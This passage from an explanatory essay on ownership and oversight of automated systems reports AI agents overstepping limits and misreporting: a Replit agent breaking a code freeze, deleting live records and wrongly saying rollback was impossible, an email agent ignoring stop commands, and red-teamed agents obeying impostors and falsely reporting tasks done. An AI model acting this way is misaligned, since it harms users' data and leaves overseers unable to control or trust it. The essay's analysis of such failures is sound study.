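| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide, both descending. |

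In STPA's terms, TCAS and the air traffic controller both commanded the Tupolev's altitude. The two TCAS units coordinated with each other, but neither sent its orders to the controller, who depended on the crews to report them by radio. He therefore did not know that he was contradicting TCAS.

The crew had to choose between the two commands, and their rules were a poor guide. The Tupolev's operations manual described TCAS in a way that gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. But the BFU, quoted by FlightGlobal, explained that following the system's order is the only procedure that fits its design. The BFU found that the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines were unstandardised, incomplete and partly contradictory. Albright (2012), in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii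 2937*, notes that US regulations clearly put TCAS first and calls it unfair to blame the Russian pilots. He also describes a near-collision over Japan 17 months earlier between two aircraft carrying 677 people. The circumstances were nearly identical, which suggests that the problem was not limited to one crew.

On the ground, one controller was working two workstations while his colleague rested, which the air navigation company's management had tolerated for years. During technical work that night, the direct phone lines to neighbouring centres were down and, without his knowledge, the visual conflict alert was unavailable. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes before the collision but could not get through. A manager in the Zurich control room had been assigned to support the Zurich controller, but he did not know that this was the manager's task and so could not use the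 help.

Authority was unclear even in the cockpit. The airline's documents named the pilot in the left-hand seat as commander, while the Russian aviation ministry's documents named the instructor in the right-hand seat. The BFU took the instructor to be in command. The copilot who twice questioned the descent had no official function on the flight and no authority to act on the crucial fact he had noticed.

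Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller says otherwise. It later asked for equipment that would send TCAS orders to the ground automatically. ICAO's procedures have since given TCAS priority, but a clear rule does not guarantee that people will follow it. In 2013 Swiss investigators reported that a crew had followed its TCAS order at first but then obeyed the controller. Their aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of another.

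### What happened when doctors defined their handoffs

Überlingen is a single accident, so it cannot show how much clearer arrangements reduce errors in ordinary work. Hospitals offer better evidence because doctors hand patients over at every change of shift. *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer and colleagues, 2014) studied residents, who are doctors in specialist training, at nine hospitals. The programme was called I-PASS, after the five parts of a handoff: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the doctor taking over restates what he or she has heard (MDedge, *Inpatient handoff program reduced errors*, 2014). The hospitals also trained the residents, had senior doctors observe them, and ran a campaign to keep the practice going.

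The researchers actively looked for errors in 10,740 admissions before and after the change, and examined written handoff documents and recordings of spoken handoffs. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm to patients fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3. According to ECRI (2014), a patient-safety organisation, harm that was not preventable did not change significantly. This is some evidence that the improvement did not come from a general fall in the severity of cases or in the reporting of harm, which would probably have reduced both kinds of harm.

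Soon's *Does a Structured Handover Actually Reduce Errors?* (2026) points out that the study had no randomisation and no control group over the same period, so something else that changed at those hospitals could account for part of the improvement. The study compared two periods in the same training programmes, and some of the residents will have changed between them. The hospitals also introduced all the changes at once, so the study cannot separate the effect of restating a handoff from that of training or of being watched by a senior doctor.

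A later project extended I-PASS to 32 hospitals, including adult and community hospitals, in two waves between 2015 and 2017. Boston Children's Hospital's *I-PASS this patient to you*, a report from the hospital where some of the researchers work, says harmful events fell by almost half. The rates came from surveys of the residents, according to ACP Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022). This was a weaker measure than the earlier one because the residents knew about the programme and may have expected it to work. Patient Safety Solutions lists a 2019 study of a family-medicine ward that also found fewer errors, again by comparing the periods before and after.

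Together, these studies make it likely that a defined handoff can reduce errors even when staff are no better qualified. They are weaker evidence about ownership as a whole. I-PASS changed what the receiving doctor knew and confirmed, so it mostly affected capacity and the clarity of duties. The studies did not test what happens when a hospital gives someone new authority or holds someone accountable for a step.

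### When the agent invents the steps

Several of these lessons apply to language-model agents. People who monitor an agent that is nearly always right will become less attentive and less skilled, much as plant operators do. Two agents with access to the same account can issue conflicting commands, and outdated data can mislead either of them.

Fitts's list has aged badly. Language models can recognise patterns, improvise and recall relevant facts from a very large store, all of which the 1951 list gave to people. Fitts and colleagues also wrote that a machine would try only as many kinds of solution as its designer had planned for, but agents routinely try solutions that no one planned. This is a problem for the methods that followed the list, because an analyst has to know the functions in advance to assign each one a level of automation, and the commands in advance to examine each one with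 STPA.

Suppose the refund agent receives a record with no date. It might pay the refund on one run, and on another ask the customer for a photograph of the postal receipt, open a claim with the courier and offer her a £20 voucher. The shop may never have considered who should approve vouchers or courier claims, and it cannot list every possible run. An agent that has ten tools and makes eight tool calls can make them in 100 million (10⁸) different sequences, before counting variations in the text of each call.

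The agent's tools are much easier to list than the sequences in which it might use them. An analyst can apply STPA's questions to each of the ten tools and assign each an owner, who decides what must be true before the tool will act. A payment tool that requires a recent warehouse confirmation will stop the kettle refund whatever steps the agent took beforehand. This requirement also guards against an omitted step, which is otherwise hard to find in a list of the agent's actions. The approach resembles the 1951 proposal for equipment that prevents controllers from breaking basic safety rules.

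Giving each tool an owner who limits its use works less well for general-purpose tools. The email tool's owner can limit who receives messages, but the agent may still promise a customer a new kettle in a permitted message. Web browsers and programs that run arbitrary code are even harder to limit, because each can perform thousands of different actions.

Alarms are also harder to design. Bainbridge suggested showing operators the target values for a process, but a step the agent invents has no target value. A shop can flag a refund above £100 far more easily than it can flag an unwise promise. Restating a handoff may also help less when the receiver is an agent, because a model can repeat an instruction accurately and then fail to follow it. The restatement is more useful if a program or a person compares it with what the agent does next.

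Rules about which command prevails carry over to AI agents better than lists of tasks do. ICAO gave the collision-avoidance system TCAS priority over a controller without having to foresee every encounter between aircraft. A shop can likewise decide that a hold from the warehouse always overrides a payment by the agent, whatever steps the agent has added. The rule will not help if nobody in the warehouse has the job of placing the hold.

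## What human approval controls

After losing £60 on the kettle, the shop might have a clerk approve every refund before the agent pays it. Each payment would then have a person's name beside it, but the approval would prove only that the clerk had the authority to release the money. Of the other conditions of ownership, capacity is most in doubt here. One way to check for it is to measure how much the clerk's decisions differ from the agent's recommendations.

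### Measuring a reviewer's influence

Douer and Meyer designed their ResQu model to put a number on a person's causal responsibility for what a partly automated system does. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If a result X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1, and a certain result has an entropy of 0. A person's responsibility for the outcome Z is then

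Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁, …, Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Here Y₁ to Yₘ are the facts that the automation gathers, Yₐ is its analysis and Yₛ is the action it selects. The top of the fraction is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains for someone who knows all of these, and the model attributes that remainder to the person. When the automation only makes a recommendation Y and a person makes the final choice X, the formula reduces to

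Resp = H(X | Y) / H(X) = [H(X, Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

Suppose the agent recommends paying half of all refund requests and refusing the other half, and the clerk follows it 95% of the time in each direction. Her own decisions also split evenly, so H(X) is 1. The uncertainty that remains once the recommendation is known is

H(X | Y) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29

Her share is therefore about 0.29. If she follows the agent 99% of the time, it falls to about 0.08, and if she always follows it, her share is zero, although she still clicks every button. (The score is not the proportion of recommendations she overrules, which is 5% in the first case.)

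Douer and Meyer also calculated what share a person ought to have, given how well the person and the automation can each tell real cases from false ones. In their main example, an automated weapon system that needs an operator's approval, the operator's share drops below 20% once the automation is more than twice as sensitive as the operator. The share rises again if the operator and the system's designers weigh mistakes very differently. An operator who mainly wants to avoid false alarms should often overrule a system designed mainly to avoid missing targets, even if the system is better at identifying them.

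The model assumes that the system's probabilities stay constant and can be learned by observing it for long enough. It leaves out time pressure. The weapon calculations also assume a rational operator who knows how good the automation is and has evidence separate from the automation's. A clerk who approves refunds using the same day-old data as the agent has no such evidence, so she could overrule the agent on the kettle only by guessing.

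### Influence without care

A clerk who ignored the agent and tossed a coin would score 1 on ResQu, because her decisions would be independent of the agent's recommendations. She would also refuse half the customers who were owed money. A clerk who rang the warehouse about every refund would nearly always agree with a good agent. If she agreed 99% of the time, she would score 0.08, the same as a colleague who read nothing and hit the wrong button once in a hundred cases. ResQu was designed to measure a reviewer's influence, not how carefully she checks, so a shop that used it to judge its reviewers would reward them for disagreeing with the agent.

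Permission prompts also distort the ratio, because an agent that asks "may I pay?" is always recommending yes. If Y records only that request, it never varies and gives no information about the clerk's answer. H(X | Y) then equals H(X), and she scores 1 even if she approves 97 requests in 100 without reading them. If she approves all of them, both entropies are zero and the ratio is undefined. A useful calculation would have to include what the agent had read and what it proposed each time.

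ResQu describes an average over many cases, which can differ sharply from a verdict on one of them. Douer and Meyer compare it with the counterfactual pivotality model, which scores a person's part in a single event as

1 / (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that person's action became decisive. Suppose a payment needs approval from two of three managers, and all three approve. No manager could have stopped it alone, but each could have done so if one colleague had refused, so N is 1 and each manager scores a half. A sole approver scores 1.

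The operator in the cheese factory who obeyed a false alert scores 0 on ResQu but 1 on the pivotality measure, because the milk would not have been lost if nobody had pressed the button. The colleagues who blamed the operator were judging a single loss, which may explain part of the disagreement. Douer and Meyer prefer ResQu's average for designing systems, because a designer does not yet know which actions and outcomes will occur. The pivotality measure is better suited to an inquiry after the event, but it gives a full score to whoever clicked last, however little that person could have known.

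### Influence in the laboratory

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested whether people behave as the model predicts. In the experiment, 60 students at Tel Aviv University played factory inspectors. They judged whether each rectangle they saw came from a batch of intact items or a batch of defective ones, which were longer on average. A red or green light gave an automated verdict. The lengths overlapped heavily for half the students, which made them weak inspectors, and only a little for the rest, which made them strong ones. Every student did 100 trials with a weak system, which classified 69% of items correctly, and 100 with a strong one, which classified 87% correctly. Only the last 50 trials with each system counted toward the results. The students then rated their own contribution on a seven-point scale.

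In a second experiment, 30 weak inspectors used two strong systems. One gave missed defects and false alarms the same relative weight as the students' points did. The other flagged items so readily that it marked 65% of the intact ones as defective.

| Inspector | System | Ideal share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
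| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Weak (second experiment) | Strong, balanced | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Weak (second experiment) | Strong, overcautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Ideal and measured shares correlated at 0.98, and measured shares and felt contribution at 0.94. Both figures rest on six averages, and a high correlation does not mean that the predictions were close. Weak inspectors with a strong, balanced system had three to four times the influence they should have had. They trusted themselves too much, and their extra influence made the inspections less accurate than the system was alone.

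The students' sense of their own contribution was fairly accurate, although it seems to have depended more on how good they thought the system was than on what they had added. They also had advantages a refund clerk would lack, since they could see the rectangle for themselves and could see on the screen after every trial whether they had been right.

### The responsibility vacuum

A reviewer with less time and no feedback may not understand the decisions at all. Romanchuk and Bondar define a responsibility vacuum for a decision *D* as

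Vacuum(*D*) ⇔ Occurred(*D*) ∧ ∀*E*: ¬(Authority(*E*, *D*) ∧ Capacity(*E*, *D*))

A vacuum occurs when a decision takes effect but nobody had both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it. A step in a vacuum has no owner, but neither does a step that someone could have checked and stopped but had no duty to look at.

Romanchuk and Bondar trace the responsibility vacuum to two rates, the number of decisions per day that need approval (*G*) and the number that a person can properly verify (*H*). A software developer who needs 20 minutes to understand each change to the shop's refund program can review 24 in an eight-hour day. She can read every change if the agents submit 20, but if they submit 240, she has two minutes for each. Whether she reads 24 carefully and approves the other 216 unread or glances at all of them, the record will list 240 approvals in her name.

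Review crosses the threshold when *G* exceeds *τH*. The factor *τ* depends on the complexity of the changes and the reviewer's skill and tools. If *τ* were 1.5, she would reach the threshold at 36 changes a day, with about 13 minutes for each. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that past that point review stops working as a test and becomes a ritual, in which the reviewer still signs off but no longer understands what she is approving. They limit the claim to decisions that are irreversible or expensive to get wrong, such as releasing software or making a payment.

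Romanchuk and Bondar think automated tests, which a manager faced with 240 changes a day would probably add, make matters worse. Test results take less time to read than code, so a reviewer with two minutes will read the results instead. As this habit spreads, reviewers become less familiar with the code, and *H* falls. The tests also cover only what somebody thought to test, so a refund program could pass all of them and still pay out on a stale record. Some checks are weaker still, such as Romanchuk and Bondar's example of a program that searches an agent's report for the words "tests: pass" and treats that claim as a test result.

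Their argument is about who understands a change, though, not how many faults get through. Extra tests could reduce the number of faults while leaving fewer people at the shop who know how its refund program works. Many companies would accept that tradeoff, and they might be right to if the program is easy to repair.

### Ways out of the vacuum

Romanchuk and Bondar offer no measurements and say their argument needs none, because for any fixed *H* some *G* exceeds the threshold. That is true, but it shows only that a company could reach the limit. Measurements would be needed to show whether many have, whether review collapses suddenly, and whether tests crowd out reading. *H* also need not stay fixed, since ten developers could give all 240 changes their 20 minutes if the shop were willing to pay them.

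A shop with one reviewer might have her carefully read a random sample of 24 of the day's 240 changes. If 12 of the 240 are faulty, she will find about one and miss the other eleven. Sampling is a good way to estimate how often the agents make mistakes, but it is unlikely to catch any particular one, so it does little to prevent faulty payments that the shop cannot recover.

Sorting changes by risk works better. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) points out that having a person read every line limits the agents' output to what people can read. It suggests independent tests, a review by the code's owner and a trial release for a risky change, and far less checking for a documentation fix. If 20 of the 240 changes touch payments or customers' data, the developer can read all 20 and still sample four of the rest. She no longer pretends to have approved the other 216, and whoever wrote the sorting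 rule is accountable for them.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, has built such a system, called RADAR, which passes some low-risk code changes without a human reviewer. According to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026), the share of changes that reviewers reached within 24 hours had fallen as AI made code easier to write, which supports Romanchuk and Bondar's account of the pressure. To be eligible to skip human review, a class of changes must have gone 60 days with no incidents, few reversals and few rejections by people. RADAR assesses bulk edits written by a language model one by one, rather than approving them as a class, because each can turn out differently.

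Romanchuk and Bondar also suggest making someone responsible for a whole batch of changes or for the system that produces them. Their argument assumes that no such role exists. The owner of a day's release would need to understand the tests, know how to reverse the release, and have the power to stop it, but would not need to understand every line. The remaining options they list are to slow the agents down, or to let the system decide and hold the organisation liable for the results. Their conclusion therefore applies only to a company that insists on individual approvals and lets its agents produce changes faster than its reviewers can review them. Such a company can no longer treat those approvals as proof that somebody understood the changes.

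### How people review agents' code

Open-source projects leave a public record of who reviewed what. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) that AI agents had submitted on GitHub. Of these, 61% had no recorded review. Among those with a review, 59% were reviewed only by AI and 10% only by people.

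Agents' changes and human changes were reviewed at similar rates. In projects that received both, 71% of the agents' changes had some review, against 65% of the human ones. A person took part in reviewing about 30% of all the agents' changes and 31% of all the human ones. The larger difference was in what people wrote. About 26% of their comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as an order to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% of their comments on human work. People were often directing the tool, and it is hard to tell from such comments whether they had judged the change. Review may also have taken place off GitHub, where the researchers could not see it.

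Other findings are mixed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' changes were reviewed less often than human ones, though review of them was becoming more common, and that they were merged faster in every month studied. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code. This suggests that at least some reviewers put more effort into reviewing agents' work and do not treat approval as a ritual.

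Even a complete set of approvals can leave ownership unclear. Bashi AI, a London start-up that builds credit-analysis software, requires every change to be approved from an account other than its author's. Its technical lead, Adam Manji, examined the approval records in *Who Approved This?* (2026). From 3 October 2026, all 263 merges into the main code, excluding routine ones by bots, had the required approval. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval was one that an AI agent had submitted through Manji's account.

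As the company intended, an agent reviewed a colleague's change, confirmed that the tests had passed and clicked "approve" as the lead. Sometimes the agent was passing on the lead's decision, and sometimes the lead had left the decision to the agent. Manji did not record which, and GitHub displayed the same approval in both cases, so nobody could tell from these records whether a person able to judge the change had done so. Before the stricter period began, a script had also recorded some failed checks as passing, so the test results were not always reliable either.

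This case shows why an auditor should ask for more than a list of approvals, though one start-up is not enough to tell how common the practice is. Manji recommends recording who made the decision separately from whose account submitted it, and keeping agents' login credentials away from the controls meant to restrain them.

### How people answer permission prompts

Coding agents also ask for permission while they work, for example to run a command or read a file. A bad answer can cause harm that no later review of the code will reveal. Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without enough checking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a related problem, approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to them.

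The most direct measurement comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise and, partway through, replaced one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Only 13.6% refused the command, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. About 17% of testers refused when the command came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

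Anthropic was arguing for its automated check, and the testers had less to lose than most users because they were not working on their own projects. Still, most of them missed the danger even near the start, which weakens the idea that approval works until reviewers get too many prompts. They did worse as the number of prompts grew, which also casts doubt on ResQu's assumption that a reviewer's behaviour stays the same over time.

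Even with better detection, someone still has to be responsible for the decision to rely on the automated check. If the check lets a harmful command through, the developer never saw the command, and the check cannot be held accountable. Anthropic itself advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

People outside the software industry do somewhat better, though on an easier task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. When a model screened the actions first, participants blocked 53.9%, even though the model had referred all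 seven to them.

A third group wrote standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked only about 40% of excessive actions. Most of their rules were set to "ask", which sent the decision back to them later, and they approved two-thirds of these requests. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133. All the groups still reported a high degree of control.

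Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counted anything beyond the original request as excess, but a user who is offered $12 travel insurance may decide that she wants it. If she understood the offer, her approval makes her responsible for the purchase more clearly than a rule would have. The approvals for reading bank transactions or deleting an old timesheet are harder to explain this way, but the experiment cannot distinguish a change of mind from inattention.

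Developers who review code carefully do not reliably take the same care when an agent asks them to approve an action. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. The figure for the other developers was 67%, and the difference could be due to chance. Approval without close review was more common among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who did not (43%). Heavy users may simply hear about more problems, but the association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Only 20% of developers said they logged or audited what their agents did. All these findings rely on developers'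 own reports, and the sample was not random.

Sometimes the approval prompt is at fault. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the actions had gone through on automatic approval, often because users had switched prompts off to avoid answering hundreds of them. In 31, the prompt had not given the user enough information. A request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains, and the user has no practical way of knowing what that will do.

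Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They found that scrutiny varied with trust, time pressure and the stakes. They warn against treating repeated approvals as a settled preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. They want approval prompts to make clear whether an action is reversible, and to distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user meant it to do.

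People do push back when they have something they can judge. Anthropic's users reject about 3% of requests to run individual commands, but 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. Rejecting a plan can just mean wanting a different one, so these rates are an imperfect measure of how carefully people review. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of the code before and after a change were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action. The two engineers at Bashi AI said their reviews mattered when they tested a change against something outside the change itself. For the refund clerk, that would be a prompt showing when the warehouse last scanned the kettle, or a phone and enough time to call and check.

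## Authority passed from user to agent to tool

A refund clerk approves payments with authority the shop gave her. An agent gets its authority through a longer chain, and the program at the end often receives only a password or a digital key. If the key allows more than anyone intended, an instruction given earlier in the chain may not stop the agent from using that extra access.

### The delegation chain

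To delegate is to give another party a task together with some authority to carry it out. Nobody should pass on more authority than they hold. Let *D* be the actions that the delegating person may take, *A* the actions that this person authorises the agent to take, and *T* the actions that the tool will accept from the agent. A sound chain then satisfies

*T* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *D*

where ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. Suppose the returns manager may approve refunds of up to £500 and authorises the agent to pay up to £100. The payment tool should reject anything larger from the agent. If the software team saves time by giving the agent the manager's own login, *T* rises to £500 while *A* stays at £100. The manager never authorised a £400 refund, but the tool will pay it.

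*D* and *A* describe authority, while *T* describes permission, a technical fact about which commands work. Permission can also outlast authority. The manager can withdraw the agent's authority in a sentence, but a key saved on a computer keeps working until it expires or someone cancels it.

Agents can delegate too. The refund agent might ask a second agent to email the courier about a missing parcel. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* distinguishes the delegator, who assigns a task, from the principal, on whose behalf an agent acts and to whom its behaviour remains answerable. Here the refund agent is the second agent's delegator, but the shop is the principal of both. The second agent needs to send one email and does not need the payment tool. Passing on only the permissions that a subtask needs, which Tomašev and colleagues call privilege attenuation, means that an attacker who takes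 over the second agent gains very little.

### Tasks, operations and outcomes

It can be hard in practice to say what *A* contains, because people rarely describe a task in the terms software uses. Huang separates three levels. People authorise tasks in ordinary language, such as "clear the refund backlog". Software permits or blocks operations, such as a single payment of up to £100. Harm appears in outcomes. If stale records led the agent to pay 900 refunds of £80 for goods that never arrived, the shop would lose £72,000 without any payment exceeding the limit. Huang imagines a record that lists 47 approvals but does not show what they lead to.

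A shop can limit some outcomes directly. A daily cap of £2,000 would have stopped those refunds after the first 25. Caps work for harms that can be totalled, but they would not catch an agent that was slowly misinforming many customers about their legal rights.

Huang also describes a Meta researcher who asked an agent to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. The agent's memory system dropped the instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk. She sent several stop commands from her phone, but it carried on until she ended the process by hand. Her limit existed only as text in the agent's memory, so the agent still had permission to delete email after that text was lost.

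Huang derives a test from the work of Tomašev and colleagues. An instruction grants a licence rather than defining a task if nobody can formally specify the expected outcome. Huang accepts that most open-ended use of agents is licensing by this standard. The test is hard to meet, since no shop could formally specify a well-handled complaint. But a shop can often specify an outcome it will not accept, such as paying for goods it does not have, and a tool can enforce that limit.

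Huang focuses mainly on sequences in which each operation looks plausible. This account fits the refund backlog but fits some real incidents less well. At PocketOS, a small software company discussed later in this section, a single command caused all the damage. The command was harmful because of what the deleted storage contained, which neither the agent nor the tool had checked.

### The confused deputy

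A program can also stay within its permissions and still serve the wrong person. In 1988 Hardy called a program a "confused deputy" if it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. For example, a shop's refund agent can pay customers from the shop's account, which customers cannot do themselves. A customer writes that the returns manager has approved a £90 goodwill payment, and the agent sends it. The payment tool confirms that the agent's key is valid and the amount is under the limit, but it cannot check whether anyone entitled to approve the payment did so.

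Language-model agents are especially prone to this because their instructions and data both arrive as text. Even a more careful model could not determine from the customer's message whether the manager had agreed. It would need confirmation from someone else or from a record that the customer could not alter.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that in high-stakes work an agent should receive permission for a single task, only for as long as the task lasts and with a person's approval where appropriate, rather than hold standing permission. A persuasive customer might still convince the agent to make the payment, but it would not go through without that permission.

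*Agents of Chaos* examined what happens when agents have broad permissions and many people can talk to them. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make a group of agents fail in a live laboratory. Four of the named agents ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. They had email accounts, a chat server, storage and command-line access, and their use of tools was unrestricted. Each agent had an owner, who had set it up and could change or withdraw its permissions. Anyone else who spoke to it was a non-owner.

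The eleven main case studies include agents that obeyed non-owners, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and passed unsafe practices to other agents. Some were vulnerable to a person posing as the owner. In one case, an agent trying to keep a secret had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its email program without reliably checking that the information was gone. In several others, agents reported that they had finished a task when the system's state showed they had not, so an owner who relied on those reports could not have supervised the work.

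A better model would fix only part of this. The researchers found that the agents could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owner, and more capable models may improve at both. But the researchers also warn against treating a displayed identity as proof of authority. Anyone can copy a name on a chat server, so the people who connect an agent to the server have to give it another way to verify its owner.

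The agents did resist some attacks, including a request to help fake emails and an attempt at manipulation. The researchers looked for single counterexamples, so their cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often. The agents could also edit their own operating instructions, which a cautious company might not allow.

### What should travel with a task

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, lists what should accompany a delegated task: authority, responsibility, accountability, clear roles and boundaries, clear intent, and a way for the parties to establish trust. Before the work starts, a specification should state who does what, which resources they may use, how often they report and what proof of competence they need.

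They would also allow a task to be delegated only if its result can be verified precisely. A delegator who cannot verify a task has to split it into smaller ones until each can be checked. "Deal with the kettle return" is hard to verify, but "confirm that the warehouse has scanned order 4417" and "pay £60 once that confirmation exists" are easy. This split would have exposed the step that nobody owned, because whoever writes the payment instruction has to say where the confirmation comes from.

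For permissions, they suggest a "delegation capability token", an access key with restrictions attached. A token might let its holder read the files in a single folder but not change them. Each party in the chain could add restrictions before passing the token on. They argue that current connections between agents and tools fall short of this. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools, gives a caller access to all of a tool or none of it, with no built-in way to make that access read-only.

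In their scheme, liability follows the contracts. If party A hires B, and B passes part of the work to C, A holds B liable for C's mistakes, and B has to recover the loss from C. A checks B's work and checks that B properly verified C's. Because nobody can expect a user to audit the tenth agent in a chain, they add "liability firebreaks", where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the user for renewed authority.

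Both choices have problems. Accepting liability means something only if a company or an insurer backs the agent, and stopping to ask produces more prompts, which can lead to approval fatigue.

The paper proposes the framework but reports no tests of it. Giving a program only the permissions it needs is an established security principle, and the proposed tokens build on existing designs. The plans for agents to bid for work, sign automated contracts and put down deposits are much more speculative. The authors concede that verification adds cost and delay, and that safety could become a luxury good. They want a minimum standard of reliability for every user.

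### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, whose tools let people make software by describing it in ordinary language. The project used a database of business contacts. According to Huang, the agent performed well enough for eight days, although Lemkin was losing trust in it.

Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, so the agent was to change nothing. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters, but the agent kept making changes. When some database queries came back empty, it ran destructive commands, which reached live business data because the development and live versions of the application shared a database. Huang reports that the agent deleted 1,206 executives' records and made up 4,000 users. It then told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered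 the data himself, and The Stack quoted Replit documentation according to which a rollback covers database changes.

Nobody properly owned the step of keeping the agent's work away from live data. Lemkin had authority over the data and had given a clear order, but he lacked the capacity to keep the two apart because he did not know they shared a database. SaaStr asks whether this was its own fault and says it never imagined that they would. Replit had designed the environment, so it had both the authority and the capacity to separate them.

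Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted that this was the company's job. He called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it should never have been possible. NDTV reported that he promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. Replit then began separating development databases from live ones. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* described this change as a beta release. Replit now gives each published application its own production database. Masad also announced a mode in which the agent can only plan. In that mode the software enforces a freeze, whereas Lemkin's freeze reduced what the agent was authorised to do without changing its permissions.

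A better-reasoning model would very probably have prevented the loss, because the agent had an explicit instruction, repeated many times, and needed no further information to obey it. A better model might also have looked up the rollback feature before declaring that it would not work. Under the swap test, separate databases would also have saved the live records, but only the better model would have kept the agent from breaking the freeze and misleading Lemkin.

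### Amazon and the Kiro agent

Amazon had far more engineering expertise and still disagreed with its own employees about what caused a 13-hour interruption at its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), in mid-December 2025. *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*, a Financial Times report (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), cited four people familiar with the matter, who said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system. Kiro determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment".

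Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers had not needed a second person's approval, as they normally would. One senior employee called the outages small but "entirely foreseeable". The employees also said the company had a target for 80% of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and tracked their progress closely.

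Amazon replied publicly that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the event affected one service, which customers use to examine their cloud costs, in one of 39 regions. It also said no customer had contacted it about the interruption. Amazon had told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

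Despite the dispute over blame, both accounts describe an agent with broader permissions than someone at Amazon had intended. The engineer had the authority to use Kiro and to let it make changes. Someone else may have had the duty to set the engineer's role correctly, but Amazon has not said who. "User error" could refer to that person, the engineer or both. Nobody has said publicly whether the engineer understood what the role permitted, so the engineer's capacity is unknown. Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to live systems, so that a second person is involved before such access can do harm.

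Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a manual action. That is true of the permission, since a person in the same role could also have deleted the environment, but a person might not have chosen to. A more cautious model might have tried a smaller repair or asked first. The Amazon case is still the hardest of the three to classify, because the public accounts do not describe the problem Kiro was trying to solve or what information it had about the environment. If nothing in that information showed that customers depended on the system, a better model might have done the same thing.

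The number of incidents is also in dispute. The Financial Times reported a second outage involving an AI tool, and Amazon called the claim "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event had happened at Amazon but outside AWS. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to defend it, and the employees who criticised it were anonymous.

The pattern recurred in March 2026, after further incidents. Amazon told the press that only one involved AI, that the cause was unrelated to AI, and that its systems had let a user's error spread further than it should have. Fortune (2026) noted that internal documents had originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor, and that CNBC reported the reference was later removed. By Amazon's own account, then, part of the problem was that its systems lacked a limit on how much damage one mistake could do.

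### PocketOS and the Railway token

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. Railway, a cloud provider, hosted its data. Cursor, a coding agent, deleted the company's live database on 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry. Cursor was running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model.

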